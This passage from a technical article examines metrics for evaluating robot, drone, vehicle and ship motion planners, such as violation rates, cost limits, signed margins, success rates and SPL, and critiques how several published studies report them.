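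$$\text{average excess}=\frac{\sum_i\sum_t e_{i,t}}{\sum_i T_i},\qquad \text{average total cost}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_i\sum_t c_{i,t}.$$

The cost $c_{i,t}$ is whatever penalty the developer assigns to a step, for example 1 point for any violation.

Suppose planners C and D each fly ten runs of 100 steps with a speed limit of 5 m/s. C flies at 5.2 m/s for one step in every run. D flies at 7 m/s for 50 steps of a single run and never speeds in the other nine.

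| Measure | Planner C | Planner D |
|---|---|---|
| Runs with a violation | 100% | 10% |
| Time steps with a violation | 1% | 5% |
| Average excess over all steps | 0.002 m/s | 0.1 m/s |
| Average total cost, 1 point per step | 1 | 5 |

D's violation rate is a tenth of C's per run but five times C's per step. The better measure depends on the harm. If the operator has to report every flight that breaks the limit, C causes ten reports and D causes one. If the limit exists to protect residents from noise, D is worse because it speeds for longer and by more. The planners also need different repairs. C might only need a slightly lower target speed, whereas D seems to have encountered a situation it cannot handle.

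As with collisions, longer runs raise the per-run violation rate. If each step had an independent 1% chance of a violation, a run of $T$ steps would contain at least one with probability $1-0.99^T$, which is 63% for 100 steps and 99.3% for 500. Real violations tend to cluster, so the increase is usually smaller.

*RLMM-Flow* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports a per-run violation rate for a robot arm on a moving base. A run counts once if any joint of the arm exceeds its limit, however often this happens. In rooms like those used for training, its planner broke a joint limit in 8% of runs and hit something in 12%. A rival planner, M2Diffuser, which corrects its plans by optimisation before the robot moves, broke a joint limit in 6% of runs and hit something in 20%. M2Diffuser's lower joint-limit rate is plausible because its optimisation targets those limits directly, but it had no such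 advantage in unfamiliar rooms, where it broke a joint limit in 13% of runs and the new planner did so in 12%.

In training, however, Wang and colleagues penalise the square of the excess, averaged over all joints and positions. A plan has 50 positions and the arm has six joints, which makes 300 values. If one joint is 0.3 radians over its limit at 20 positions, the penalty before scaling is

$$\frac{20\times0.3^2}{300}=0.006 .$$

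If training reduces the excess to 0.03 radians, the penalty falls to a hundredth of that, but the run still counts as a violation.

Geng and colleagues report violation rates per time step on a recording that they did not use for training. They use fixed limits and a constraint learned from human driving. The learned constraint relies on a function $\phi$ that is low for movements resembling those of human drivers, and a step violates this constraint if $\phi$ exceeds 0.05.

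| Planner | Speed and motion limits | Distance to vehicle in front | Learned constraint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beam search | 32.22% | 3.83% | 0.00% |
| Convex optimisation | 5.84% | 3.31% | 0.08% |
| Constrained policy optimization | 5.61% | 3.45% | 0.08% |
| MDP-ICL | 5.25% | 3.28% | 0.06% |

Beam search, which builds a plan step by step and keeps only the most promising options, violates the learned constraint least often, but the speed and motion limits by far the most often. Ranking planners by the learned constraint alone (the last column) would therefore favor beam search despite its violations of the other limits. The differences in that column are also tiny compared with those in the first column.

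Geng and colleagues report a headline violation rate of 0.0% for learned constraints. Their planner did achieve 0.00% on recordings from roundabouts, but the same results include a rate of 4.70% in a row labelled "collision". They define this constraint violation as coming within 10 metres of the vehicle in front, so the rate probably includes following too closely as well as contact. If the trajectories have 50 steps each, 4.70% could mean violations at two or three steps in every trajectory, or at every step in about one trajectory in 21. The share of trajectories without any violation would distinguish these cases, but Geng and colleagues define this measure without including it in their main results.

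### Cost limits in safe reinforcement learning

A developer can also set a limit during training. In safe reinforcement learning, the planner receives a cost as well as a reward, typically 1 point for each step in which it breaks a constraint. If $C(\tau)$ is the total cost of run $\tau$, training looks for the planner $\pi$ with the highest expected return $J(\pi)$ among those that satisfy

$$\mathbb{E}\left[C(\tau)\right]\le d ,$$

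where $d$ is the cost limit. Safety Gym, a set of simulated robot tasks that OpenAI released in 2019, helped to make this approach standard. Its developers set $d$ to 25 for runs of 1,000 steps, and researchers often use the same value with its successor, Safety-Gymnasium (2023).

The limit applies to the average cost across runs. Suppose planner E has a cost of 0 in 90% of its runs and 250 in the other 10%. Its average cost is 25, so it meets the limit, although it is in violation for a quarter of each run in that 10%. Planner F has a cost of 25 in every run and also meets the limit.

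| Requirement | Planner E | Planner F |
|---|---|---|
| Average cost of at most 25 | met | met |
| Cost above 25 in at most 5% of runs | not met | met |
| Cost of at most 25 in every run | not met | met |
| Runs without any violation | 90% | 0% |

Planner F is preferable if short violations are harmless but long ones are not. Planner E is preferable if even a single step in violation is unacceptable, though neither planner would then be fit for use. The average cost does not distinguish between them in either case.

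A limit on the average does give some protection against very costly runs. Since costs cannot be negative, Markov's inequality gives

$$P\left(C\ge k\right)\le\frac{d}{k}.$$

With $d=25$, at most 10% of runs can have a cost of 250 or more, but every run could still have a cost of 25. A developer who relied on the average alone to ensure that no more than 1% of runs contain a violation would have to set $d$ to 0.01. A planner may learn very little under that limit, because almost anything new it tries would exceed it. It is more direct to limit the probability of a high-cost run, as the second requirement in the table does, but this is harder to train for because a run just above the threshold counts the same as a disastrous one.

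One of the planners that Geng and colleagues tested used constrained policy optimization, which trains with a limit on average cost. Its violation rate of 5.61% for speed and motion is compatible with such a limit if the limit is above zero.

When a limit must hold in every run, developers usually add a check outside the learned model, such as an optimiser that accepts only plans within the limit. Geng and colleagues add such a check for speed, but still report a 3.34% violation rate for the speed limit on the roundabout recordings. In general, an optimiser may find no plan that satisfies every constraint, or the vehicle may not follow the plan exactly. Violations therefore still need to be measured in the resulting motion, even when the plan has a hard constraint.

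### Traffic law with thresholds

Driving benchmarks often score traffic violations by severity. *Driving is a Game* (Distelzweig, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes how nuPlan does this. A car gets the full driving-direction score if it travels up to 2 metres against oncoming traffic, half for between 2 and 6 metres, and none for more than 6. The speed-limit score falls continuously from 1 towards 0 as the violation grows.

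NAVSIM v2 uses the same two distances, but *CodeWAM* adds that the benchmark measures them within a one-second window and excludes intersections. The thresholds are therefore effectively speeds. A car that drives in the oncoming lane at 1.5 m/s for a whole 4-second scene covers 6 metres there but keeps the full score, because it covers only 1.5 metres in any one second. A car at 10 m/s covers the same 6 metres in 0.6 seconds and scores 0. This is partly reasonable, because a slow car gives oncoming drivers more time to react, but it also occupies their lane for longer.

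Developers can lose a benchmark's partial scores when they turn its rules into training data. *When an Evaluation Rule Writes Training Labels* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2026) examines GTRS-Dense, a planner that learns to predict NAVSIM's scores for thousands of candidate trajectories and then picks one. Its training program changes every driving-direction score of 0.5 to 0, so the planner doesn't learn to distinguish small intrusions from large ones.

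Guo and colleagues also found a programming error in the driving-direction test in the first version of NAVSIM. The code should have added up the distance over one second, but it summed across candidate trajectories instead. As a result, all 103,288 recorded human drives in the training set got a perfect score, including 2,003 that score below 1 in the second version. A test that reports no violations may therefore be broken, and running it on a trajectory that clearly breaks the rule is an easy way to check.

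### Early and substantial action at sea

Some laws set no numerical limits. The International Regulations for Preventing Collisions at Sea require a ship that must give way to take "early and substantial action to keep well clear". Any change of course or speed should be large enough for another ship to notice easily, and the regulations advise against a series of small changes. An officer can judge what this means in a given situation, but a test program needs numerical thresholds for time, angle and distance.

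Suppose two ships approach each other head-on at 10 knots each, so they are 2 nautical miles apart six minutes before they would meet. One planner turns its ship by 35 degrees five minutes before they would meet, and another turns by 25 degrees ten minutes before. Both ships pass at a safe distance.

| Definition of "early and substantial" | Late, large turn | Early, small turn |
|---|---|---|
| At least 30 degrees, 6 minutes before | violation | violation |
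| At least 20 degrees, 6 minutes before | violation | compliant |
| At least 30 degrees, 4 minutes before | compliant | violation |

All three definitions are defensible, but the choice between them determines which planner has the lower violation rate. A paper that compares ship planners should therefore repeat the count with several values and report whether the planners' ranking changes. The total angle isn't enough either, because six turns of 5 degrees add up to 30 degrees, yet the regulations discourage such a series of small turns.

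The program also has to decide which rule applies. When two motor vessels cross, one must normally give way while the other keeps its course and speed. A planner that turns away when it should hold its course breaks the rule, even if the turn increases the distance between the ships. But if the other ship fails to give way, the regulations eventually require the planner to act. A different rule applies when one ship overtakes another, which means approaching from more than 22.5 degrees behind the other ship's beam, the direction at right angles to its length. Near this boundary, a planner with a noisy estimate of the other ship's heading may apply one rule while the test program applies another.

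### Temporal logic and signed margins

Temporal logic expresses such rules precisely by combining conditions on measured quantities with terms such as "always", "eventually" and "within three minutes". The ship rule could become "whenever the ship has to give way, it changes course by at least 30 degrees within three minutes". One form, signal temporal logic, also gives a margin, usually called robustness, that is positive if the run satisfies the rule and negative if the run breaks it. The size of the margin shows by how much.

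For a condition that must always hold, the margin is the smallest value over the run. With a speed limit of 5 m/s,

$$\rho=\min_t\,(5-v_t),$$

so a top speed of 4.5 m/s gives +0.5 and one of 7 m/s gives −2. For a condition that must hold at some point, the program takes the largest value instead. NAVSIM v2's lane-keeping rule requires that at every moment outside intersections, the car comes within 0.5 metres of the centreline at some point in the next 2 seconds. If $y_s$ is the distance from the centreline at time $s$, then

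$$\rho=\min_t\ \max_{t\le s\le t+2}\,(0.5-|y_s|).$$

The car that stays 0.6 metres off-centre has a margin of −0.1. The car that swings out by 3 metres has a margin of +0.3 if it is otherwise 0.2 metres off-centre. The formula measures precisely how well each car satisfies the rule, so a weakness in the rule gives the swinging car the higher margin.

Signed margins can distinguish between planners that have no violations. If two drones never exceed a 5 m/s speed limit, but one regularly flies at 4.9 m/s and the other at 4 m/s, their violation rates are both zero while their margins are 0.1 m/s and 1 m/s. A small gust of wind could push the first drone over the limit.

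When a rule combines different quantities, the result can depend on the units. For example, a speed limit that applies only in a residential zone requires the drone to be outside the zone or slow enough. For "or", the program takes the larger of the two margins. If the drone is 2 metres inside the zone and flies 1 m/s too fast, the margins are −2 and −1, so the result is −1. If the program measured distance in kilometres, the margins would be −0.002 and −1, and the result would be −0.002. The sign is the same, but the violation looks 500 times smaller. Developers avoid this by dividing each quantity by a typical value, and a paper also needs to state the values they chose.

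Averaging margins over runs can hide violations. Planner D broke the speed limit by 2 m/s in one run out of ten. If it stayed 1 m/s below the limit in the other nine, its average margin is

$$\frac{9\times1-2}{10}=0.7 ,$$

which looks like compliance. A paper that reports the average margin should therefore also report the share of runs with a negative one.

### Rules that good drivers break

A careful driver will cross into the opposite lane to get round a broken-down truck. The regulations for ships allow vessels to depart from the rules when necessary to avoid immediate danger. A test without such exceptions gives a planner that waits behind the truck indefinitely a better score than one that safely goes round it. Developers can add exceptions one by one, but they are unlikely to think of every case.

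NAVSIM v2 uses the recorded human driver as a guide. If $m$ is the score for one rule, the benchmark replaces it with

$$\text{filtered score}=\begin{cases}1 & \text{if } m_{\text{human}}=0\\ m_{\text{planner}} & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

Cao and colleagues introduced a filter that does not penalise a planner for breaking a rule that the human driver also broke in the same scene. They intended it to allow for justified manoeuvres, such as passing an obstacle, and for errors in the recorded data. They warned that it could hide important failures, because human driving is not always safe.

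The filter applies often. Guo and colleagues found that the human driver fails at least one rule in 12,576 of the 103,288 training scenes (12.2%) and in 1,816 of the 12,146 test scenes (15.0%). Most of the failures in the training scenes are in lane keeping, with 9,982 scenes. In another 2,156, the driver appears to run a red light. Drivers are unlikely to run red lights in 2% of scenes that last only a few seconds, so many of these cases are probably data errors, which the filter is right to ignore.

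The filter ignores severity. If the human driver drifted 0.6 metres off-centre for 2 seconds, a planner that spends the whole scene 3 metres off-centre also passes for lane keeping. The filter can also be too strict, because it requires a human score of exactly 0. Human drivers scored below 1 for driving direction in 2,003 training scenes but 0 in only 876. In the other 1,127, a planner that copied the human exactly would get half the score.

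The filter can reverse a ranking. Suppose a test has 100 scenes, and the human driver breaks the rule in 15 of them.

| | Planner G | Planner H |
|---|---|---|
| Violations in the 15 scenes where the human also broke the rule | 10 | 2 |
| Violations in the other 85 scenes | 5 | 8 |
| Violation rate without the filter | 15% | 10% |
| Violation rate with the filter | 5% | 8% |

If the human violations are data errors or justified manoeuvres, the filtered rates are fairer and G is the better planner. If the violations result from careless driving, H is better, but the filtered rates don't show it.

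Cao and colleagues warn that switching the filter on or off can change the scores, as can a newer version of NumPy, the numerical library the benchmark uses. The processor can also affect them. When Guo and colleagues recomputed the GTRS-Dense training scores on a newer Intel processor, none of the 4,992 scenes matched the published file on all nine scores. The software had used a different calculation routine on the newer chip, which changed the car's simulated motion. With the old routine, 4,991 of the scenes matched.

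The filter affects training more than it affects any single score. GTRS-Dense learns from 16,384 candidate trajectories per scene, and if the human driver failed a rule, the label program marks all of them as passing it. In the typical scene where the human driver failed the lane-keeping rule, 14,391 of the candidates had actually failed it too. Half of the trajectories that the filter changed to a pass strayed more than 6 metres from the centreline, so many were clear failures.

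The planner learned less about lane keeping as a result. Guo and colleagues measured how often the planner gave a better lane-keeping score to a trajectory that kept to the lane than to one that did not, where guessing would be right half the time. In typical test scenes where the filter applied to lane keeping, the planner was right 71% of the time, compared with 98% in similar scenes where the filter did not apply. They then trained the planner a little further, once with the published labels and once with the unfiltered ones, using three training seeds for each. Unfiltered labels raised the lane-keeping score by 2.5 to 3.5 points in test scenes where the human had failed a rule, and by less than 1 point elsewhere. However, the planner's successive plans became less consistent, and its overall score did not clearly change.

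Removing the filter from the benchmark also causes problems. Guo and colleagues cite an audit in which even the replayed human drives scored zero in scenes with a lot of interaction once the filter was off, although errors in the simulated motion also affected those scores. A developer could instead exclude a scene from the violation rate for any rule that the human broke in it. G would then have a violation rate of 5/85 (5.9%) and H a rate of 8/85 (9.4%). This avoids counting a doubtful scene as a success, but it ignores G's ten violations in the other 15 scenes. Reporting the two groups separately, with 10/15 and 5/85 for G and 2/15 and 8/85 for H, would show readers that the ranking depends on whether the human drivers had good reason to break the rule.

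## Success rate and the treatment of failed runs

A drone that hovers at its starting point will rarely hit anything or break a rule. The success rate measures how often a planner also completes its task, but developers have to decide what counts as success. The ten drone missions described earlier had success rates from 6/10 to 8/10, depending only on whether a collision or speeding counted as failure. Definitions also differ in how close the vehicle must get to the goal, whether it must stop there and how long it may take.

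### Reaching the goal

Let $d_t$ be the distance to the goal at time step $t$, $\varepsilon$ the tolerance and $T$ the last step of the run. A test can require the vehicle to pass through the goal region, to end the run there, or to stay there for the last $h$ steps:

$$\min_t d_t\le\varepsilon,\qquad d_T\le\varepsilon,\qquad \max_{T-h\le t\le T}d_t\le\varepsilon .$$

A drone that flies over its landing area and carries on has reached its goal but failed to stop there. *A Comprehensive Survey and Systematic Real-World Evaluation of Embodied Vision-and-Language Navigation* (2026), which covers robots that follow written instructions, counts this as "oracle success". The ordinary success rate in that field requires the robot to stop within a set distance of the goal, typically 3 metres. A planner whose oracle success rate is much higher than its ordinary one can find the goal but has trouble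 deciding when to stop.

Anderson, Chang and colleagues (2018), in *On Evaluation of Embodied Navigation Agents*, recommend counting a run as a failure unless the robot signals that it has finished, so that it gets no credit for reaching the goal by chance. They also recommend measuring the remaining distance along the shortest route the robot could take, because a robot 30 centimetres from the goal in a straight line may be on the wrong side of a wall. Their default tolerance is twice the robot's width, or 0.4 metres for a robot 0.2 metres wide.

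A strict definition of success can make the success rate much lower than the collision rate suggests. Wang and colleagues, who developed the RLMM-Flow planner for a robot arm on a moving base, count a run as successful only if the gripper ends within 4 centimetres and 20 degrees of its target, with no collision and no violation of the robot's motion limits. On a real robot, their planner succeeded in 32% of runs, hit something in 9% and broke a joint limit in 6%. At least 53% of runs therefore failed for some other reason, such as missing the target position, so the collision rate would be little help to a developer trying to improve the planner.

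### Deadlines and timeouts

A test cannot run forever, so most success rates depend on a time limit. Zhang, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *TCBiRRT*, show this dependence directly. They compared planners for two robot arms that carry a module together while assembling a structure in space. If a planner solves $n_t$ of $n$ tasks within a computing time $t$, its success rate is

$$p(t)=\frac{n_t}{n},$$

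which they plot as a curve. In the first of their three scenes, their planner TCBiRRT solved 94 of 100 tasks within 1,000 seconds, and LCBiRRT-LPO, a rival that uses neural networks, solved 92. The two look equally good at that limit. But the 40 fastest solutions took TCBiRRT 0.8 seconds on average and LCBiRRT-LPO 43 seconds, so the gap would probably be much wider with a limit of a few seconds.

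Timeouts can make a planner look safe, as they did for the social force planner in the simulated crowd. When Yao and colleagues changed how the pedestrians moved, the social force planner collided in 6.72% of runs, compared with 10.00% for model-predictive control, which repeatedly optimises the next few seconds of motion. But social force timed out in 81.20% of runs and model-predictive control in only 0.24%. Some of the timed-out runs would have ended in a collision if they had continued, so 6.72% is a lower bound on the social force planner's collision rate without a time limit.

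### Success per drone and per team

When several vehicles share a run, developers can count successful vehicles or successful runs. Chiu, Huang and colleagues (2025) count both in *LEARN*. They trained a planner for teams of palm-sized drones and tested it in simulation with eight drones among obstacles, in 50 random trials per task. A drone succeeds if it gets within 0.1 metres of its goal without a collision, and the team succeeds only if all eight drones do.

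If each of $n$ drones succeeds with probability $p$, independently of the others, the team succeeds with probability $p^n$. For eight drones that each succeed 95% of the time, the team's success probability is $0.95^8 \approx 0.66$. The table compares such estimates with the measured rates for LEARN and ES2, a conventional planner in which the drones share their planned trajectories.

| Planner and task | Success per drone | Success per team | Per team if independent |
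|---|---|---|---|
| LEARN, straight line | 97.5% | 88% | 82% |
| ES2, straight line | 95.0% | 78% | 66% |
| LEARN, swapped goals | 84.3% | 48% | 26% |
| ES2, swapped goals | 86.0% | 44% | 30% |

The measured team rates are higher than the estimates because failures cluster. When two drones hit each other, for example, both fail in the same run.

When the drones have to swap sides, ES2 has the higher success rate per drone, but LEARN has the higher rate per team. LEARN had about 1.26 failed drones per run and ES2 about 1.12, but fewer LEARN runs had any failures (52%, compared with 56% for ES2). A failed LEARN run had 2.4 failed drones on average, and a failed ES2 run had 2.0. Chiu and colleagues suggest that LEARN does better as a team because its training reward adds up the performance of all the drones, whereas ES2's drones plan separately. Both differences are small, at 7 drones out of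 400 and 2 teams out of 50.

The better rate depends on the job. If each drone delivers its own parcel, an operator needs the rate per drone. If one crash ends the mission for all of them, the rate per team is the relevant one. A reader who knows only the average rate per drone can still put limits on the team rate:

$$\max\bigl(0,\ 1-n(1-p)\bigr)\ \le\ p_{\text{team}}\ \le\ p .$$

With eight drones and a success rate of 95% per drone, the team rate could be anywhere from 60% to 95%, and this range widens as the team grows. When Chiu and colleagues increased the number of drones on the straight-line task from 8 to 24, LEARN's success rate per drone fell from 97.5% to 88.2%, but its team rate fell from 88% to 16%.

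### Missing and incomplete runs

Chiu and colleagues report an "incomplete" rate for LEARN but define it in two conflicting ways, once in the same words as the team success rate and once as the share of runs in which at least one drone collided or failed to arrive. Neither definition fits LEARN's straight-line results, which have a team success rate of 88% and an incomplete rate of 0%. The numbers make sense if the incomplete rate ignores collisions, in which case every drone reached its goal, but in 12% of the runs at least one hit something on the way and recovered.

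Some of the LEARN rates also suggest that a run is missing. With 50 trials, every team success rate should be a multiple of 2%, but Chiu and colleagues reported rates such as 87.8% and 83.7% when they tested slower communication between the drones. These rates match 43 and 41 successes in 49 runs. If the missing run was a failure, the 87.8% should be 86%.

A simulator crash can leave a run without a result. Suppose a planner succeeds in 90 of 100 runs and fails in 5, and the simulator crashes in the other 5. Leaving out the crashes gives a success rate of 90/95, or 94.7%, and counting them as failures gives 90%. If the crashes are unrelated to the planner, the best solution is to repeat those runs, as *AerialDojo-200K* does. If repeating them is impossible, a paper can give the range from 90% to 95%, which covers every possible outcome of the lost runs.

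A run should count as a failure when the planner's own software fails, because the same thing could happen in use. With 24 drones in the swapped-goals task, ES2 stalled before it could start computing trajectories. Chiu and colleagues note that this gave it a much lower collision rate. Repeating or dropping such runs would hide a serious weakness.

### Averages over successful runs

Travel time is hard to define for a vehicle that never arrives, so many papers average it over successful runs only. This can make the better planner look slower. Suppose planners E and F each fly the same 100 missions. E completes 60 easy ones in 20 seconds each and fails the rest. F completes the same 60 in the same time, plus 30 hard ones in 40 seconds each. F's average is

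$$\frac{60\times20+30\times40}{90}=26.7\ \text{seconds},$$

compared with 20 seconds for E, although F is never slower than E on any mission that both complete.

In a test by Yao and colleagues where pedestrians walked in tight groups, the social force planner had the shortest average time of all the planners, 9.41 seconds, but it reached the goal in only 32 of 1,250 runs (2.56%) and collided in the rest. The most successful version of their own planner reached the goal in 94.51% of runs and took 21.16 seconds on average. Averaging over all runs can also make a planner that usually fails look efficient. Yao and colleagues average path length this way, and social force again has the lowest figure, 9.91 metres, probably because collisions cut most of its runs short.

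One remedy is to compare planners only on the missions that all of them completed. E and F then both average 20 seconds. But a single weak planner can remove most of the missions from the comparison. If social force were included in the test with pedestrian groups, at most 32 of the 1,250 runs would remain, and they would probably be the easiest.

Zhang and colleagues instead average the same number of successes for each planner. They sort planner $A$'s solution times from fastest to slowest and average the first $n^{\min}$ of them:

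$$\bar t^{A}=\frac{1}{n^{\min}}\sum_{i=1}^{n^{\min}}t_i^{A}.$$

With $n^{\min}=60$, E and F again tie at 20 seconds. But this rule keeps only the fastest runs of a planner that succeeds often, and the planners' averages may cover different tasks. In the third scene, Zhang and colleagues set $n^{\min}$ to 15 because LCBiRRT-LPO had solved only 15 of the 100 tasks. Its average of 479 seconds therefore covers all of its successes, while TCBiRRT's average of 0.87 seconds covers only the fastest 15 of its 93 successes. This makes the claim that TCBiRRT is 551 times faster hard to interpret. In another comparison in the same scene, with $n^{\min}=70$, TCBiRRT averaged 16.33 seconds. TCBiRRT is clearly the faster planner, but the size of its lead depends heavily on how many runs are averaged.

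The rule for which solutions to count can change which scene looks harder. In Zhang and colleagues' results, TCBiRRT averaged 2.12 seconds over 30 solutions in the second scene and 0.87 seconds over 15 in the third, which makes the second look harder. When they counted 70 solutions in each scene, the averages were 14.03 and 16.33 seconds, which makes the third look harder.

A developer can also include every mission in the average and assign the full time limit to each failure. With a limit of 60 seconds, E averages 36 seconds and F averages 30, so F is ahead. However, the averages depend on the limit, and a planner that crashes after 5 seconds is assigned the same 60 seconds as one that is still flying safely when time runs out. The developer therefore still needs the success and collision rates alongside the averages.

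### Success weighted by path length

Anderson and colleagues proposed a single measure that gives failed runs a value of zero. Success weighted by path length, usually shortened to SPL, is

$$\text{SPL}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i\ \text{successful}}\min\left(1,\ \frac{\ell_i}{p_i}\right),$$

where $N$ counts all runs, including the failed ones, $\ell_i$ is the length of the shortest path to the goal in run $i$ and $p_i$ is the length of the path the robot took. If E and F always take the shortest path, E scores 0.60 and F scores 0.90. Extra successes can only raise the score, so SPL avoids the problem with averages over successful runs.

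Very different planners can get the same score on success weighted by path length (SPL). A planner that succeeds in half its runs by the shortest path scores 0.5, and so does one that always succeeds but travels twice as far as necessary. SPL accounts for safety only if the definition of success does. Even if a collision makes a run a failure, SPL can favour the more dangerous planner. Suppose the shortest path through a crowd is 10 metres long. A robot that takes it and arrives without a collision in 90% of runs scores 0.90. A robot that travels 15 metres around the crowd and arrives safely in 98% of runs scores 0.65, although it fails only a fifth as often.

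The shortest path is also not always the fastest. *Success Weighted by Completion Time* (2021) points out that SPL encourages tight turns around obstacles, even if the robot has to slow down to make them, and does not penalise pauses. The paper proposes replacing path length with completion time. Completion time is closer to what the operator cares about when a drone has to finish before its battery runs out.

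*ObjectNav Revisited* (2020) warns against comparing SPL between sets of tasks with different path lengths, because short paths leave less room for error. A 1-metre detour reduces the score of a successful run to 0.67 if the shortest path is 2 metres, but only to 0.95 if it is 20 metres. A planner could therefore have a lower SPL in small apartments than in large offices without navigating any worse.

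SPL also requires the shortest path, which developers often have to estimate. *Mine Odyssey* (2026), a benchmark of 180 tasks in the game Minecraft, computes it on a grid with a simplified model of how a player can move. It records positions about once a second and estimates the path taken by joining them with straight lines. These lines cut off any detour between recordings, so the measured path tends to be too short and the score too high. The formula caps each run's score at 1, which prevents impossible scores but also hides some of the errors.

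### A data-collecting drone among other drones

In *Learning-Based UAV Path Planning for Data Collection with Integrated Collision Avoidance* (2023), Wang, Gursoy and colleagues, a different group from the one behind RLMM-Flow, used reinforcement learning to train a drone to collect data from 5 to 10 devices on the ground and reach its destination before a deadline, normally 100 seconds. The drone must avoid no-fly zones and other drones, whose plans it does not know and which it can detect only at close range. Each test result is an average over 5,000 random missions.

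The study reports four metrics:

- The success rate is the share of missions in which the drone arrives before the deadline without a collision.
- The data collection rate is the share of the data that the drone collects within successful missions.
- The data collection and success rate is the product of the success rate and the data collection rate.
- The collision rate covers collisions with other drones.

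Success does not require the drone to collect any data, so a drone that flew straight to its destination would have a high success rate. Only the data collection rate would show that it had not done its job. But this metric leaves out failed missions, so it has the same weakness as a travel time averaged over successes. The data collection rate stays between 99.7% and 99.9% in nearly all of the tests, even when the success rate varies by several points.

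The product of the two rates treats all data from failed missions as lost. This is reasonable if the drone stores the data on board and crashes, but too strict if the drone arrives a few seconds late. With ten devices, the success rate is 91.5% and the data collection rate is 99.8%, so the product is 91.3%. If every failed mission had also collected all its data, the share of data collected over all missions would be 99.8%. The true share lies between 91.3% and 99.8%, but it cannot be calculated from the published rates.

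Two published values of the product are impossible, because a product of two rates cannot exceed either rate. For eight devices, the study gives a success rate of 92.9%, a data collection rate of 99.8% and a product of 95.45%, but the correct product is 92.7%. For nine devices, it gives a product of 92.71%, which is higher than the success rate of 92.5%. That figure matches the correct value for eight devices, so the entries may have slipped by one column. With the printed values, the drone seems to do better with eight devices than with five, six or seven, but the recomputed values fall steadily from 95.4% with five devices to 91.3% with ten. Derived metrics like this one are worth recomputing whenever a paper gives the rates behind them.

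Going from five devices to ten reduces the success rate from 95.5% to 91.5%, mainly because the drone runs out of time on the longer missions. The collision rate rises only from 3.3% to 3.7%. With a deadline of 200 seconds, the success rates are 96.7% and 95.9%, so the gap shrinks from 4 points to less than 1.

Wang and colleagues also varied the number of other drones under three settings. Setting 1 has a test area scaled to 100 by 100 units, a deadline of 100 seconds, a collision penalty of 10 in the reward and a distance buffer of 0.2. The penalty begins when the gap between two drones falls below the buffer. Setting 2 has a deadline of 200 seconds, a penalty of 30 and a buffer of 1. Setting 3 keeps the 200-second deadline and raises the penalty to 50 and the buffer to 10.

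| Metric | 2 other drones | 6 | 8 | 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Setting 1, success | 96.0% | 93.9% | 92.2% | 90.7% |
| Setting 1, collisions | 1.0% | 3.5% | 5.0% | 7.9% |
| Setting 2, success | 94.4% | 92.7% | 93.2% | 91.8% |
| Setting 2, collisions | 0.4% | 1.7% | 1.9% | 3.2% |
| Setting 3, success | 99.0% | 98.8% | 98.8% | 98.2% |
| Setting 3, collisions | 0.1% | 0.2% | 0.3% | 0.4% |

With two other drones, setting 2 has fewer collisions than setting 1 but also a lower success rate, so the choice depends on how bad a collision is compared with an unfinished mission. With eight or more, setting 2 is better on both metrics. A paper that tested only one of these traffic levels could have presented its result as general.

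The reason for the difference is unclear because the deadline, penalty and buffer all change between settings 1 and 2. Setting 2's longer deadline should make success easier, yet about 5% of its missions fail without hitting another drone, compared with 1.4% to 3% under setting 1. The drone may have become so cautious that it ran out of time, or it may have entered no-fly zones more often. A separate timeout rate would help to distinguish these explanations. Caution alone does not seem to be the problem, since setting 3 has the largest penalty and buffer and the best results in every column. A developer would have to vary one parameter at a time to find out what each change contributes.

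With 20 other drones, the collision rate was 0.6%, compared with 29.1% for a version whose training ignored other drones. The 0.6% matches the result for setting 3, whereas setting 1 already had a collision rate of 7.9% with 12 other drones. For setting 3 with 12 other drones, the text gives 0.9% but the table gives 0.4%.

Wang and colleagues also compared their planner with a simple method that flies to each device in turn. Without other drones around, the simple method took 112.54 seconds on average and the learned planner took 70.95 seconds, mainly because it spent less time turning. A successful mission usually had to finish within 100 seconds, so the 112.54-second average must either include missions that would usually count as failures or come from a test with a longer deadline.

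## Data collected and energy used, and their trade against safety

A data-collection drone has to gather as much data as it can on one battery and still land safely. These aims conflict because every detour around a no-fly zone uses energy that could have taken the drone to another device. Gong and Chang report data, energy and safety metrics for the same missions in a simulated city, so their results show how the three interact.

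### The mission and the planners

The drone crosses the 500-metre square of city from corner to corner. The square contains one to three no-fly zones, one to three blocks of buildings and one to three residential zones with a speed limit of 5 m/s, all rectangles with sides of 50 to 200 metres. Three to seven other drones are in the air, and the drone detects them only within 20 metres. Each ground device holds 1 to 3 units of data. Time is divided into equal slots. The drone flies for the first half of each slot, then hovers for the second half and collects data from one device. It carries 1,000,000 joules but may use at most 800,000 on a mission.

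The main comparison covers five planners:

- The heuristic is the rule-based planner described earlier, which always heads for the nearest device with data left.
- The language-model planner asks DeepSeek-R1, a large language model, for every action.
- SAC, short for soft actor-critic, is a reinforcement learning method that trains a network to earn a high return while keeping its actions varied enough to explore.
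- SAC+LLM trains the same kind of network, but at random steps during training the language model picks the action.
- Gong and Chang's own planner uses the language model only when a building, a restricted zone or another drone is nearby. The rest of the time, it uses a network trained with SAC.

A later version of the paper adds two more reinforcement learning methods, PPO and DDPG.

The trained networks receive every device's position and remaining data, and the location of every zone. The language-model planner receives only what lies within 50 metres of the drone, plus the two nearest devices, so it cannot plan a route through all the devices. Gong and Chang observed that it mostly flew to the nearest device, but this may be due to its inputs rather than to the language model.

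### Six metrics

Suppose a planner flies $N$ missions. In mission $i$ it collects $D_i$ of the $D_i^{\text{tot}}$ units of data and uses $E_i$ of the $E_i^{\text{tot}}$ joules it carries. Then

$$\text{data collection rate}=\frac{\sum_i D_i}{\sum_i D_i^{\text{tot}}},\qquad \text{energy consumption rate}=\frac{\sum_i E_i}{\sum_i E_i^{\text{tot}}}.$$

Three other metrics are shares of missions:

$$\text{collision rate}=\frac{N_C}{N},\qquad \text{landing rate}=\frac{N_L}{N},\qquad \text{regulatory violation rate}=\frac{N_V}{N}.$$

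$N_C$ counts missions in which the drone hits a building or another drone or enters a no-fly zone. $N_L$ counts those in which it reaches the landing area before its energy runs out, and $N_V$ those in which it speeds in a residential zone. The first version of the paper also reports a yield rate, for which higher is better. In the usual sense of the word, yield is output per unit of input, which here would be

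$$\text{yield}=\frac{\text{data collection rate}}{\text{energy consumption rate}} .$$

These definitions count entering a no-fly zone as a collision, even though it breaks a law and may not involve any contact. The regulatory violation rate counts only speeding. Suppose planners A and B fly 100 missions each, and no mission has more than one kind of event.

| | Planner A | Planner B |
|---|---|---|
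| Missions with contact | 1 | 4 |
| Missions that enter a no-fly zone | 5 | 0 |
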